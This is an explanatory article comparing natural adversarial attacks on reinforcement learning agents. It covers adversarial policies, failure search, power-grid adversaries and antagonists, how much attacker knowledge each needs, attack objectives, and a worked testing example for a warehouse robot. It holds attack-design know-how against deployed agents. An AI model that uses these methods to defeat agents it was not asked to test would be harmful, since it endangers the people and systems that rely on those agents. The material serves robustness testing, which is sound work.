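# Natural adversarial example attacks in reinforcement learning: information requirements, objectives and transfer compared

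## What natural adversarial examples are, and how published attacks have been compared

In reinforcement learning, a natural adversarial example is a situation that can arise through ordinary play or from ordinary starting conditions, and in which a trained agent fails. The agent observes its surroundings accurately and its code is unaltered, but it still crashes the car or loses to a far weaker opponent. Researchers search for such situations either to see whether a hostile player could exploit the agent or to find where it fails before anyone relies on it. The literature calls the search methods attacks in both cases.

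### Agents, policies and victims

Reinforcement learning trains an *agent* by trial and error in an *environment*, such as a video game, a physics simulation or a model of a power grid. At each time step the environment is in some *state*, which could be the position and speed of every object or the arrangement of stones on a Go board. The agent receives an *observation* of all or part of the state and chooses an *action*. The environment then moves to a new state and returns a *reward*, a number that measures how well the step went. An *episode* is one run from a starting state to an end, such as a single game of Go.

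The agent's *policy*, usually written $\pi$, is the rule by which it turns observations into actions. In the work discussed here that rule is a neural network or has one at its core. Training adjusts the policy to make the expected total reward of an episode as large as possible:

$$\mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t r_t\Big]$$

Here $r_t$ is the reward at step $t$, and the discount factor $\gamma$, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. Many algorithms also learn a *value function*, which estimates how much reward the agent will still collect from a given state. The Q-value $Q(s,a)$ is the reward still to come if the agent takes action $a$ in state $s$ and follows its policy afterwards. An agent with accurate Q-values can choose well by taking the action with the highest Q-value.

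Researchers have tried natural attacks mostly on agents from five training algorithms:

- DQN (deep Q-network) trains a neural network to estimate the Q-value of each available action and picks the best.
- D3QN (duelling double deep Q-network) refines DQN. It uses separate networks to choose and to score the next action, which curbs overestimates, and it splits each Q-value into the worth of the state and the extra worth of the action.
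- QMIX is for cooperative teams. It trains one Q-network per agent together with a network that mixes their outputs into a value for the team, and afterwards each agent acts on its own observations.
- PPO (proximal policy optimisation) adjusts the policy directly, and limits how far each update can move it.
- D4PG (distributed distributional deterministic policy gradient) handles continuous actions such as steering angles. It learns a whole distribution of possible returns where DQN learns an average.

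Developers usually freeze an agent's policy once training ends. Nearly everything below depends on the agent under attack, called the *victim*, being frozen in this way. Because a frozen victim no longer learns, the attacker can treat it as part of the environment and practise against it for as long as the computing budget lasts. This requires only *query access*, which means running the victim repeatedly and observing what happens without seeing its parameters.

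### Altered inputs and genuine situations

The first attacks on reinforcement learning agents were not natural in this sense. They came over from image classification, where tiny, carefully computed changes to a picture can make a neural network mislabel it. Huang and colleagues brought the idea to game-playing agents in 2017, using the fast gradient sign method at every time step. Yu and Sun, in *Natural Black-Box Adversarial Examples against Deep Reinforcement Learning*, give the formula for the change:

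$$\delta_t = \varepsilon \cdot \mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_{s_t} J(s_t, \pi(s_t))\big)$$

$J$ is a loss that grows as the victim's preferred action becomes less likely. The attacker uses the gradient to find which direction of change in each pixel raises this loss, then moves every pixel by $\varepsilon$ in that direction. The victim then acts on $s_t + \delta_t$ while the game is still in $s_t$. Very small changes can be enough. When Yu and Sun ran this attack on an agent that averaged about 346 points in the Atari game Breakout, a change of 0.0005 per pixel cut its average score to about 19.

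In a *perturbation attack*, the attacker directly alters the victim's observations, actions or messages. In *Adversarial Policies* (2019), Gleave and colleagues started from the objection that most attackers cannot do this. A rival robot or another driver, for example, cannot edit the pixels in someone else's camera feed. They asked whether an attacker could instead create "natural observations that are adversarial" just by acting in an environment shared with the victim. In zero-sum games between simulated humanoid robots, their adversaries reliably beat victims that had trained by playing against copies of themselves.

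In the notation above, a victim facing a natural attack acts on $s_t$ itself, with no $\delta_t$. The attacker influences only which $s_t$ occurs, using moves or starting conditions that the environment allows. A developer can defend against a perturbation attack by securing the camera or the network link, but this doesn't stop a natural attack because the victim's observations are genuine. A guarantee that the victim behaves the same under every small change to an observation covers only the neighbourhood of that observation, and a natural adversarial example may be far from any observation the developer checked.

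How much an attacker must know is also separate from what the attacker must control. *Constrained Black-Box Attacks Against Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes perturbation attacks on teams that don't require the records of observations and actions attackers normally need to train a stand-in for the victim. The attacker can therefore know very little, but must still be able to alter the team's observations. By contrast, according to *Neutral Agent-based Adversarial Policy Learning against Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025), adversarial policies require no access to the victim's observations, actions or rewards, but the attacker must control an agent in the environment.

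Published classifications do not always follow this distinction. *Adversarial Attacks on Reinforcement Learning-based Medical Questionnaire Systems* (2025) sorts attacks into state perturbations and environment manipulations, and reasonably puts adversarial policies in the second class. It also puts an attack by Zhao and colleagues there, which predicts the victim's future actions. Yu and Sun say this attack uses the predictions to compute perturbations, so it belongs in the first class.

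### Two other uses of "natural"

The word itself causes more confusion than the classifications do, because at least two other groups of attacks go by it.

Yu and Sun mean that the altered image looks realistic. Their attack, advRL-GAN, encodes the current game screen into a compact set of features, shifts those features, and decodes the result into a new screen with a generative adversarial network. That is a pair of networks in which one produces images and the other tries to tell them from real ones. The victim receives the generated screen, and the attack gains whatever reward the victim loses. In Breakout the victim's average fell from about 346 to 38, with smaller pixel changes than the rival methods made. However realistic the screen looks, the game was never in the state it depicts, so by the definition used here advRL-GAN is a perturbation attack. (The "black-box" in the title also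 needs a gloss. The attack uses no parameters or gradients, but its training does use the action that the victim's policy ranks worst in each state, which an onlooker who saw only the chosen moves would not know.)

The second use appears in *Adversarial Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning Requires Redefining Robustness* (Korkmaz, 2023), where the natural changes are ones that a camera or video link might introduce: changes in brightness and contrast, blur, compression artefacts, a slight rotation, a shift of a pixel or two, or a change of perspective. These changes are not computed from the victim's network, but their strength varies by game, with rotations between 1.4 and 5 degrees. They work well. In the Atari game BankHeist, rotating the screen by 1.4 degrees cost a DQN-type agent 99.7% of its score, measured against a fixed minimum, while a perturbation optimised against that agent cost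 it 98.2%.

Another of Korkmaz's findings is a good reason to keep these senses separate. Adversarial training, which hardens a policy against small computed perturbations, produced agents whose performance collapsed over a wide range of brightness settings that barely affected ordinary agents. There were exceptions, such as BankHeist, where blurring ruined the ordinary agent's performance but barely affected one of the two adversarially trained agents. Still, robustness to one kind of altered image did not carry over to another, and there is even less reason to expect it to carry over to real situations the agent has never encountered.

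Korkmaz's cases are closer to natural adversarial examples than Yu and Sun's, since a knocked camera really does deliver a rotated image. They still differ from natural adversarial examples because the change is to the victim's observation, not to the situation being observed. When a paper or vendor reports that an agent withstands "natural" adversarial examples, readers can check whether the victim saw an altered image of a familiar situation or an accurate image of an unfamiliar one.

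### The survey by Standen, Kim and Szabo

The most systematic comparison of natural attacks so far is part of a wider survey, *SoK* (short for "systematisation of knowledge") by Standen, Kim and Szabo (2023). The survey reviews attacks on trained agents and defences against them, emphasising environments with several agents.

To build their collection, they ran two keyword searches over ten conferences in machine learning, multi-agent systems and computer security, going back to 2010, which found 160 and 88 papers. They found another 147 by forward snowballing, or following up the papers that cite a chosen starting paper. The total was 350, presumably because some papers turned up more than once. They then kept papers that used an attack on an already trained system, or a defence against one, and dropped any with fewer than five pages or no experiments. That left 85 papers, which they cut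 to 57 after closer reading.

The procedure is careful, but it was not designed around natural adversarial examples. The three starting papers for the snowballing all concern other kinds of attack. One covers attacks that alter observations, and the other two cover attacks through the messages that agents send each other. None of the ten conferences focuses on robotics or control, so a robotics paper on finding failures could enter only by citing one of those three papers. The table of natural attacks is best read as a sample of the field up to about 2021.

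In their survey, Standen and colleagues sort attacks into five *attack vectors*, the routes by which an attacker reaches the victim. In an action perturbation, the attacker changes the action after the victim has chosen it. In an observation perturbation, the attacker changes what the victim sees. Communication perturbations intercept and alter messages between cooperating agents, while malicious communications are new messages from an agent that is allowed to send them. The fifth vector is natural adversarial examples, in which the attacker uses valid actions to bring about states that harm the victim. Observation perturbations dominate the literature, with 32 attacks listed in the survey's appendix, compared with six rows for natural adversarial examples. A malicious message is also a valid action, but the survey separates the two vectors because a natural attack reaches its target only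 indirectly, through the environment.

Earlier work on perturbations lands where one would hope in this scheme. Three of Korkmaz's previous papers appear under observation perturbations, as "generalisation attacks".

The survey's table of natural attacks has six rows. Failure search, by Uesato and colleagues, looks for starting conditions from which an agent crashes or otherwise fails. Two rows cover adversarial policies, which are opponents trained to beat a fixed victim. Wu and colleagues developed a white-box version. Gleave and colleagues introduced a black-box version, which Guo and colleagues extended to games that are not zero-sum. Two more rows cover Pan and colleagues' adversaries against agents that run power grids. In the last row, Phan and colleagues replace members of a cooperative team with antagonists, agents trained to make the team fail.

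| Attack | Information | Objective | Transfer attack | Attacked algorithms | Framework |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Failure search | Black-box | State-based | No | D4PG | MDP |
| Adversarial policy, white-box version | White-box | Untargeted | No | PPO | MDP |
| Adversarial policy, black-box version | Black-box | Reward-based | No | PPO | SG |
| White-box power-grid adversary | White-box | Reward-based | No | KAIST, PARL, NANYANG, D3QN | MDP |
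| Black-box power-grid adversary | Black-box | Reward-based | Yes | KAIST, PARL, NANYANG, D3QN | Failure-MDP |
| Antagonists | Black-box | Reward-based | No | DQN, QMIX | POSG |

White-box attacks use knowledge of the victim's internals and black-box attacks don't, although papers define the boundary differently. A state-based objective is to bring the victim into a particular kind of state, such as a crash, while a reward-based objective concerns accumulated reward. "Untargeted" attacks only try to change the victim's behaviour. KAIST, PARL and NANYANG are grid-control agents rather than algorithms, and are named after the teams behind them. The framework column gives the formal model. A Markov decision process (MDP) has one decision-maker, a stochastic game (SG) has several, and a partially observable stochastic game (POSG) has several who each see only part of the state.

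A "No" in the transfer column means that the paper did not build its attack on one agent and use it on another, not that anyone tried and failed. The framework column records what each paper used, whether or not the choice was apt. Three of the six rows list an MDP, although Standen and colleagues judge elsewhere that an MDP cannot represent a natural attack because it has no place for an adversary. Their judgment is a criticism of common practice and does not contradict the table.

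The first row cites the wrong paper for failure search. It cites the survey's reference 42, *Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks* (2018), which is about how weak attacks make a defence look stronger than it is. The correct source is reference 72, *Rigorous Agent Evaluation*, which came out as a preprint in late 2018 and at a conference in 2019. Uesato is the first author of both, which makes the mistake understandable. The survey's general classification confirms the error, because it lists reference 72 under both black-box and state-based attacks and reference 42 under neither.

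Another passage, on research gaps, describes state-based natural attacks as unstudied. It may refer only to attacks in which an opponent lures the victim towards a chosen state, but as written it conflicts with the table's first row.

The survey rates natural adversarial examples as the most feasible of the five attack vectors, but also the most difficult and the least effective. They are feasible because the attacker supposedly needs only the ability to act in the environment. They are difficult because the attacker has to find situations that the victim neither met in training nor learned to handle by generalising, and better training leaves fewer such situations.

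The claim that natural attacks are easy to carry out is roughly right for the black-box attacks in the table, but two of the six attacks need access to the victim's internals, which is much harder to get than a place in the game. The claim that natural attacks are the least effective has much weaker support. The table doesn't record how much damage each attack did, and the papers it draws on use different environments. When Standen and colleagues return to the claim, they state it as a belief and call for someone to measure it. They also describe the attack by Guo and colleagues as highly effective in the strategy game StarCraft II. Outside the survey, *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) recounts that the Go program KataGo lost more than 97% of its games to adversarial policies that human amateurs can easily beat. This doesn't show that natural attacks are stronger than perturbations,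 since nobody ran the two side by side. But a tester who skips natural attacks because a survey ranked them last would be relying on an opinion.

All of this describes the preprint of January 2023. The journal version, *Adversarial Machine Learning Attacks and Defences in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Standen, Kim and Szabo, 2025), is a 35-page article in *ACM Computing Surveys*. At least the part on formal models changed between the two versions. The preprint proposes two new models, one for altered observations and one for altered actions, whereas *Finding the Weakest Link* (Standen, Kim and Szabo, 2026) credits the journal article with an "Adversarial Partially Observable Stochastic Game", a name that does not appear in the preprint. This does not show whether the table also changed, so the six rows should be cited as the preprint's, and the wrong reference should not be attributed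 to the journal article without checking its table.

The field has also advanced since January 2023. The table omits the KataGo attack, Adversarial Minority Influence and MADRID. In Adversarial Minority Influence, an attacker controls a few members of a cooperative team and uses them to influence the rest. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* presents MADRID as a fast way to search for settings that expose a victim's weaknesses without using gradients or training an opponent.

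## Recording what an attacker must know and control

When researchers call an attack "black-box", they usually mean that the attacker cannot read the victim's parameters, the numbers in its network that training adjusts. A tester choosing an attack needs to know much more, including what the attacker must control. Standen and colleagues, for example, give this label both to failure search and to the adversarial policies of Gleave and colleagues, but a tester may well be able to carry out only one of them. Failure search requires the tester to choose the situation in which the victim starts, while an adversarial policy requires the tester to control a second agent and play against the victim for millions of time steps.

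### Where the labels conflict

In *Adversarial Policies*, the attacker has unlimited access to the victim's actions but cannot see its weights or activations (the intermediate values the network computes to produce an action). Gleave and colleagues call this level of access black-box. Each adversary trained for 20 million time steps against the exact victim it would later face.

Pan, Lee and colleagues (2021), in *Improving Robustness of Reinforcement Learning for Power System Control with Adversarial Training*, did much the same to agents that run power grids. Their adversary disconnects power lines, at most once every $k$ steps, and its reward is the negative of the grid agent's. They call the attack white-box when the adversary trains against the exact agent it will attack, reasoning that the attacker has the agent's parameters. In their black-box version, the attacker trains a separate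 grid agent, trains the adversary against that agent, and then uses the adversary against the real target. Yet the caption of their first figure reads "We require only black-box access to the agent."

The caption seems more accurate. In the training Pan and colleagues describe, the adversary disconnects lines and learns from what happens next. It computes nothing from the agent's weights, so an attacker should only need to be able to run the agent. Having the weights helps mainly because it lets the attacker run a copy.

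The survey's other white-box label is also doubtful. In *Adversarial Policy Training against Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Wu, Guo and colleagues state that their attacker has no access to the victim's policy network. The attacker knows the victim's observations and actions, uses them to train an approximate copy of the network, and uses the copy to estimate when the victim attends to the adversary. Schott, Delas and colleagues (2024), in *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning Through Adversarial Attacks and Training*, classify the attack as black-box, which fits better. So neither of the natural attacks that Standen and colleagues mark as white-box appears to require the victim's weights, and a tester who lacks them can use more attacks than the survey's table suggests.

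Attacks that need no access to the victim's weights still differ in what they require. In *Adversarial Policy Learning in Two-player Competitive Games*, Guo, Wu and colleagues (2021) assume that the attacker cannot see the victim's observations but knows the victim's reward at every step. They argue that players can usually work out this reward from the result and from running statistics, such as the number of enemies killed in StarCraft II. That may be true of a video game, but a company's delivery robot doesn't display a score from which an attacker could infer its reward.

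In the failure search described in *Rigorous Agent Evaluation* (Uesato, Kumar and colleagues, 2018), the tester sets a starting condition, runs the finished agent and sees only whether it failed. The efficient version of the search also uses records of how weaker versions of the agent failed during training. With those records, it took a median of 33 episodes to make a simulated humanoid fall, compared with 110,000 for random testing. The 33 episodes exclude the 300,000 training episodes that produced the records. A developer already has such records, but an outside attacker almost certainly does not.

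### How surveys and threat models grade access

Some researchers add a "grey-box" grade between white-box and black-box, but they define it differently. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2023) uses it for an attacker who can run the victim's network on any input but cannot read the weights. An ordinary opponent has less access, since it sees the victim's moves only in positions that come up in play. The paper keeps "black-box" for weaker access, the extreme case being an attack on a victim the attacker has never queried. *Beyond Vulnerabilities* (2025), a survey of attacks on computer vision, classes an attacker who sees only inputs and outputs as black-box. Its grey-box attacker knows something about the network's architecture or has similar training data.

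*A Survey on Reinforcement Learning Security with Application to Autonomous Driving* (Demontis, Pintor and colleagues, 2021) lists six things an attacker might know: the training data, the observations, the learning algorithm, the learned policy, the actions and the reward. An attacker who knows all six is white-box, one who knows only some is grey-box, and one who knows none is black-box. Standen and colleagues have a separate "no information" grade for attacks that use no knowledge of the victim, such as rotating its screen.

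More recent threat models have not settled the matter:

- *Multi-Agent Framework for Threat Mitigation and Resilience in AI-Based Systems* (2025) defines black-box as no direct access to the model, code or data, and grey-box as partial access. Its white-box attacker has internal access to "some" of the same assets, so the upper boundary is unclear.
- In *Advantage-based Temporal Attack in Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the black-box attacker knows nothing about the inside of the victim's policy but can still interact with the victim's environment, and trains a substitute policy there.
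- *Reinforcement Learning Disrupts Gradient-Based Adversarial Optimization* (2026), which concerns models that classify inputs, splits black-box access in two. One attacker trains a substitute on the same dataset, and the other can only query the real model.

The 2026 paper on classifiers orders its attackers from most to least access, but this order does not fully apply to agents. An attacker needs the training environment, or something like it, to train a substitute agent, and needs access to the victim to query it. A tester could have either one without the other.

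The table shows how several of these sources would grade an attacker who can run the victim and watch its actions but cannot read its network.

| Source | Grade |
|---|---|
| *Adversarial Policies* | Black-box |
| Schott and colleagues | Black-box |
| *Beyond Vulnerabilities* | Black-box |
| Wang and colleagues | Grey-box, if the attacker can also choose any input |
| Demontis and colleagues | Grey-box |
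| Pan and colleagues | Black-box in the figure caption, but the text calls training on the exact agent white-box |

In *Constrained Black-Box Attacks Against Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Andam, Bentahar and Hedabou rank attackers more finely by what they have. The best-informed attacker has the policy's weights, followed by attackers with pairs of observations and actions, those with observations alone, and those with nothing. Andam and colleagues argue that an attacker may not be able to get even observation-action pairs once a system is deployed. This is a fair challenge to Wu and colleagues, whose attack depends on these pairs.

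Their own attacks, however, are perturbation attacks. One reads the agents' observations and alters them so that team members disagree about, for example, a target's location. The other adds a fixed pattern of changes without reading anything. Even this least-informed attacker knows the number of agents and the size and numerical range of their observations. The ranking covers only knowledge, so a tester also has to record what the attacker controls.

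### The checklist

It helps to record what an attacker must know and control separately for building the attack and for using it, because either stage can require more than the other. Schott and colleagues describe a perturbation attack that passes gradients through the victim's network during training but then runs without access to the network's internals. The Go adversary of Wang and colleagues still needs the victim's network, or a copy of it, during a game, because it uses the network to predict replies as it looks ahead.

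- **The victim's parameters.** Can the attacker read the weights and compute gradients from them? If the weights serve only to provide a copy to run, the requirement is really query access.
- **Its internal activations.** Can the attacker see what the network computes as it acts? In Casper, Hadfield-Menell and Kreiman (2022), in *White-Box Adversarial Policies in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, the adversary receives this information as an input, so it needs a live connection to the victim when it plays.
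- **Its observations, actions and rewards.** These need separate answers. Wu and colleagues need the observations and actions, whereas Guo and colleagues need the rewards.
- **Its training history.** Does the attacker have logs of earlier failures, or saved earlier versions of the victim? Uesato and colleagues use logs. Wang and colleagues train against successively later saved versions, which KataGo's developers publish.
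- **Query access and the number of episodes.** Can the attacker run the victim on any input or only in situations that arise in play, and how many times?
- **A simulator.** Can the attacker practise in a copy of the environment? At ten decisions a second, the 20 million steps in *Adversarial Policies* would take a physical robot about 23 days without a break.
- **Control of the starting condition.** Can the attacker choose where an episode begins? When using the attack, the attacker must be able to arrange that condition or wait for it to occur.
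- **Control of another agent.** What may that agent do, and what can it see? The power-grid adversary acts on the state of the whole network, which is far more than a saboteur at a single substation would know.

Failure search is an exception to the survey's rule that a natural attacker must be able to act in the environment. The tester controls how the episode starts but takes no action during it.

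### Filling it in for a warehouse robot

Suppose a company wants to test a robot that carries shelves around its warehouse. The supplier will not release the weights of the robot's controller, but has provided the controller as a sealed program that runs in a simulator. The company can also control a forklift in the simulator.

| Item | Building the attack in the simulator | Using it in the warehouse |
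|---|---|---|
| Parameters | No | No |
| Internal activations | No | No |
| Observations | Yes, the simulator produces them | No |
| Actions | Yes | Yes, by watching the robot |
| Rewards | No, but deliveries and collisions are visible | No, but deliveries and collisions are visible |
| Training history | No | No |
| Query access | Yes, within the computing budget | A few supervised runs |
| Simulator | Yes | No |
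| Starting condition | Yes | Partly, by moving shelves and vehicles |
| Another agent | Yes, the simulated forklift | Yes, a real forklift |

The tester can start with random failure search, but it gives limited reassurance. If the robot gets through 10,000 random starts without failing, the tester can be 95% confident only that it fails on fewer than about 3 in 10,000 starts. The efficient search needs the supplier's training logs, which might be easier to get than the weights. In the simplest version by Uesato and colleagues, each record consists of a starting condition, whether the agent failed, and how far training had got. A supplier could share these records without sharing the network.

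The tester could also train the forklift as an adversary. If the simulator runs 1,000 steps a second, 20 million steps take under six hours. The tester would have to limit what the forklift may do, since ramming the robot would defeat any controller and so reveal nothing about this one. Similarly, Gleave and colleagues kept to zero-sum games because even the best possible policy may be exploitable in a collaborative activity like driving.

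The tester can also use Wu and colleagues' method, because the simulator can record the robot's observations alongside its actions. For Guo and colleagues' method, the tester would have to approximate the robot's reward from deliveries and collisions, and the result would depend on how good the approximation was. The tester could also adapt the "white-box" power-grid attack by training an adversary to close aisles instead of disconnecting power lines. If the robot works in a team and the tester can replace a teammate, the tester can use antagonists as well.

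The tester cannot use the attack by Casper and colleagues, because the sealed program does not expose its activations. The tester also cannot use the Go method as published, because there are no earlier versions of the controller available to train against. Andam and colleagues included simulated warehouse robots among their test tasks, but to use their attacks the tester would have to falsify the robot's sensor readings, which would not test how the robot copes with real situations.

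If the supplier took back the sealed program, the tester would still have a simulator but no victim to run in it, so neither random failure search nor direct training against the robot would be possible. The tester would have to train a substitute robot, attack it, and then test in supervised runs whether the attack also worked on the real one.

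## Stating the attack's objective and its formal model

Suppose the company with the warehouse robot trains its simulated forklift and reports that the attack works. That could mean the robot hit a shelf, made fewer deliveries, turned left where the tester wanted it to, or only behaved unusually. An attack can succeed by one of these measures and fail by another, so the company needs to state the attack's objective, ideally as a formula. It also needs to state the formal model, meaning who acts, who sees what and who receives which reward. The formal model shows why the forklift's success against a robot that has stopped learning may reveal little about a robot that is still learning.

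### Four kinds of objective

Standen and colleagues define four classes of objective in words, and the formulas below are one way to make them exact. In each formula, the attacker chooses $\psi$, which may be a starting condition or a policy for another agent, while the victim's policy $\pi$ stays fixed. $\psi$ and chance then determine the states $s_t$, the victim's actions $a_t$ and the victim's rewards $r_t$.

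For a *state-based* objective, the attacker picks a set $F$ of states, such as all those in which the robot touches an obstacle, and makes it as likely as possible that the episode reaches one of them:

$$\max_\psi \; \Pr_\psi\big[\,s_t \in F \text{ for some } t\,\big]$$

For a *reward-based* objective, the attacker makes the victim's expected total reward as small as possible:

$$\min_\psi \; \mathbb{E}_\psi\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t r_t\Big]$$

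*Rethinking Adversarial Policies* (Liu, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2023) calls this the standard objective for an adversarial policy. The survey's reward-based class is wider because it also includes attackers who maximise a reward of their own. The two aims coincide in a zero-sum game, where one side's gain is the other's loss, but can differ in other games. Standen and colleagues describe an adversary that sends messages to a cooperative team mainly to raise its own reward, and harms the team only as a side effect.

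An *action-targeted* objective names an action $a^\dagger(s)$ that the attacker wants the victim to take in each state. The attacker then maximises the share of the episode's $T$ steps on which the victim complies:

$$\max_\psi \; \mathbb{E}_\psi\Big[\frac{1}{T}\sum_t \mathbb{1}\{a_t = a^\dagger(s_t)\}\Big]$$

The symbol $\mathbb{1}\{\cdot\}$ equals 1 when the statement in the braces is true and 0 otherwise.

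An *untargeted* attack has no particular outcome in view and only tries to change what the victim does. For a perturbation attack this is easy to define, since one can compare the victim's response to the altered observation with its response to the true one. A natural attack alters no observation, so the comparison needs some other baseline, such as the victim's behaviour against an ordinary opponent:

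$$\max_\psi \; D\big(P_\psi, P_0\big)$$

Here $P_\psi$ is the distribution of the victim's actions under attack, $P_0$ is the distribution under ordinary conditions, and $D$ measures how far apart they are. A large $D$ does not necessarily mean harm, because a robot might respond to the forklift by taking a very different route that is just as quick.

The survey lists a single untargeted natural attack, by Wu and colleagues. Liu and colleagues count the same attack among those that directly minimise the victim's return, which would make it reward-based. The disagreement is easier to understand if we separate the loss used to train an attack from the result used to judge it. Designers can train an adversary partly on how far it shifts the victim's behaviour and still judge it by how often it wins. *Policy Disruption in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes later adversarial policies as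 using losses that either amplify differences in policy or degrade the victim's return, and criticises researchers for designing these losses by hand and sharing them across tasks. Its own attack learns a separate adversarial reward for each task by interacting with the victim. Readers can learn very little from the training reward of such an attack, so the tester has to state separately what counted as success.

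### Failure probability as a reward

Uesato and colleagues note that the victim's probability of failing from a given start is also the value function of an adversary that receives an undiscounted reward of 1 for each failure. This removes much of the distinction in the survey's table, which lists a state-based objective for failure search and a reward-based one for most adversarial policies.

To see why, give the adversary a reward of 1 when the episode first enters $F$, end the episode there, and give it 0 at every other step. Its total reward is then 1 if the victim fails and 0 if it doesn't. The expected value of a quantity that can only be 1 or 0 is the probability that it is 1, so

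$$\mathbb{E}_\psi\Big[\sum_t r'_t\Big] = \Pr_\psi\big[\,s_t \in F \text{ for some } t\,\big]$$

where $r'_t$ is the adversary's reward. Any state-based objective can therefore serve as a reward for an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm.

The words "without discounting" matter because discounting favors early failures. With a discount factor of 0.99, a failure at step 10 is worth about 0.90 to the adversary and a failure at step 200 about 0.13. The adversary would then prefer a 20% chance of failure at step 10, worth 0.18, to a certain failure at step 200. Many algorithms discount by default, so a tester who wants the most probable failure could end up with an attack optimized mostly for early failures.

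Adversarial policies often use a yes-or-no reward of this kind. In *Adversarial Policies*, the adversary receives a positive reward at the end of an episode if it wins and a negative one if it loses or draws. Apart from discounting, maximising that reward means maximising the probability of a win. *Toward Evaluating Robustness of Reinforcement Learning with Adversarial Policy* (2023) states its objective as minimising the victim's expected reward, but its attacker cannot see the reward the victim trained on, which may contain complicated extra terms. The attacker instead uses an indicator that equals 1 when the victim completes its task. Minimising the expected value of this indicator is the same as maximising the probability of failure, so the attack is effectively state-based, although it is described as reward-based.

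The same rewriting shows how to approach state-based natural attacks, which the survey calls unstudied, and action-targeted ones, which it places in the same research gap. To lure a victim into a chosen state, an attacker can give an adversary a reward of 1 when the victim reaches that state. To induce a chosen action, the attacker can give a reward of 1 each time the victim takes that action. Experiments would be needed to determine whether training with these rewards finds a successful adversary.

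### Rare failures against everyday losses

A real difference does remain, between a rare yes-or-no event and a graded loss. Suppose the warehouse robot earns 100 in an ordinary run and 0 in a run that ends in a collision. Attack A causes a collision in 10% of runs and has no effect on the rest. Attack B makes the robot hesitate, so that every run earns 70, but it never causes a collision. The mean rewards are

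$$\text{A: } 0.1 \times 0 + 0.9 \times 100 = 90 \qquad \text{B: } 70$$

Attack B is stronger by the reward-based objective because it lowers the robot's reward by 30 points a run, while attack A lowers it by only 10. Attack A is stronger by the state-based objective because it causes failures in 10% of runs and B causes none. A company would want to know about A if it were worried about injuries to its staff, and about B if it were worried about throughput. A tester who trained an adversary only to minimise mean reward could find B and truthfully report that the strongest attack found caused no collisions.

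Whether the two objectives rank the attacks differently depends on the reward for a failed run. If a collision earns $R$ instead of 0, the mean reward under attack A is $90 + 0.1R$, which falls below 70 when $R$ is less than −200, and both objectives then rank A first. The ranking also depends on the definition of failure. If the tester counts any run that earns less than 80 as a failure, the robot fails every time under attack B and still only 10% of the time under attack A.

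In Pan and colleagues' power-grid experiments, minimising reward and causing an early blackout are mostly the same objective. The agent earns a positive reward for each step of normal operation and nothing during a blackout, so an early blackout loses it nearly all its reward. Pan and colleagues report both mean reward and the number of steps before a blackout. For one agent, on the larger of the two main test grids, an adversary trained against that agent cut mean reward from 41.2 to −80.8, on a scale from −100 to 100, and survival from 738 steps to 35. It would hardly have mattered which of the two measures the adversary optimised. This agreement results from how the competition's organisers designed the reward, and a tester can check for it in advance by comparing the reward lost in a failure with the reward lost on an ordinary bad day.

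### Measuring how close a failure came

A yes-or-no objective captures what the tester cares about but is a poor guide for a search. If an agent fails once in 100,000 runs, nearly every run returns the same answer, and the tester learns nothing about which way to look. Engineers who test aircraft and cars in simulation have long worked on this problem, and *A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems* (Corso, Moss et al., 2020) reviews their methods. The usual remedy is a cost function that falls as the system gets closer to failing and drops below a threshold exactly when it fails. For collisions, a common choice is the distance at closest approach.

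When a safety requirement is more complicated, engineers often write it in temporal logic, a formal language for statements about what must happen always, eventually or until something else happens. A measure called *robustness* then gives the margin by which a run satisfies the requirement, and is negative if the run violates it. One of Corso and colleagues' examples is that two aircraft must never be less than 500 feet apart horizontally and less than 100 feet apart vertically at the same moment. With $d_h$ and $d_v$ for the two distances, the standard rules give

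$$\rho = \min_t \, \max\big(d_h(t) - 500,\; d_v(t) - 100\big)$$

The formula takes the maximum because enough separation in either direction keeps the aircraft safe, and the minimum picks out the worst moment. If the aircraft come closest at 600 feet horizontally and 50 vertically, the robustness is 100. At 520 and 50 feet it is 20, and at 450 and 50 feet it is −50, which is a violation. A search can use these falling values to move toward a violation.

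A graded measure can greatly reduce the number of runs needed to find rare failures. Suppose a robot collides once in 100,000 runs, and the tester can choose five decreasing distances, ending at contact, such that a tenth of all runs come within the first distance, a tenth of those come within the second, and so on. These fractions multiply to $0.1^5$, or 1 in 100,000. In multilevel splitting, the tester keeps the closest tenth of the runs at each stage, varies them at random, and repeats. With 1,000 runs at the start of each stage, the tester reaches collisions after thousands or tens of thousands of runs, depending on how many extra runs the random variation takes. Direct testing takes 100,000 runs on average to produce one collision.

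Uesato and colleagues chose to rely on the records of weaker agents rather than a graded measure of failure. They say that the cross-entropy method, a classical technique that gradually shifts its tests towards the likeliest failures, would have needed far more than 300,000 episodes on their humanoid, because the search received only a yes-or-no result. Yet they defined a fall as the head dropping below a fixed height, so the lowest head height in each episode could in principle have served as a graded score. This score might not have helped much, since a humanoid that stands steadily until it suddenly trips gives little warning.

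Graded measures also have drawbacks. *Falsification of Autonomous Systems in Rich Environments* (2024) points out that robustness requires knowledge of the domain, can be hard to calculate, and generally suits only continuous quantities. Corso and colleagues add that variables with large values can dominate it. In the aircraft example, horizontal distances run to thousands of feet and vertical ones to hundreds, so the horizontal term often decides the result. A graded measure can also make normal operation look like near-failure, as with a warehouse robot designed to pass safely within a hand's width of shelves.

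A tester can use both pass-or-fail results and graded values. *Bayesian Safety Validation for Failure Probability Estimation of Black-Box Systems* (2023) presents a method that works with pass-or-fail results alone, but builds a more informative model of where failures lie if the system supplies a value between 0 and 1. In current practice, the final test is still pass-or-fail. Khandait (2026), in *ARCH-COMP 2026*, reports on a competition in which entrants must find inputs that violate requirements written in temporal logic, whatever measure guides their search.

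For natural attacks there is a further question, which is how likely the failure is to happen by itself. Adaptive stress testing, another method in Corso and colleagues' review, builds this into the reward:

$$r'_t = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if the system has failed} \\ -\lambda & \text{if time has run out without a failure} \\ \log p(x_t \mid s_t) & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

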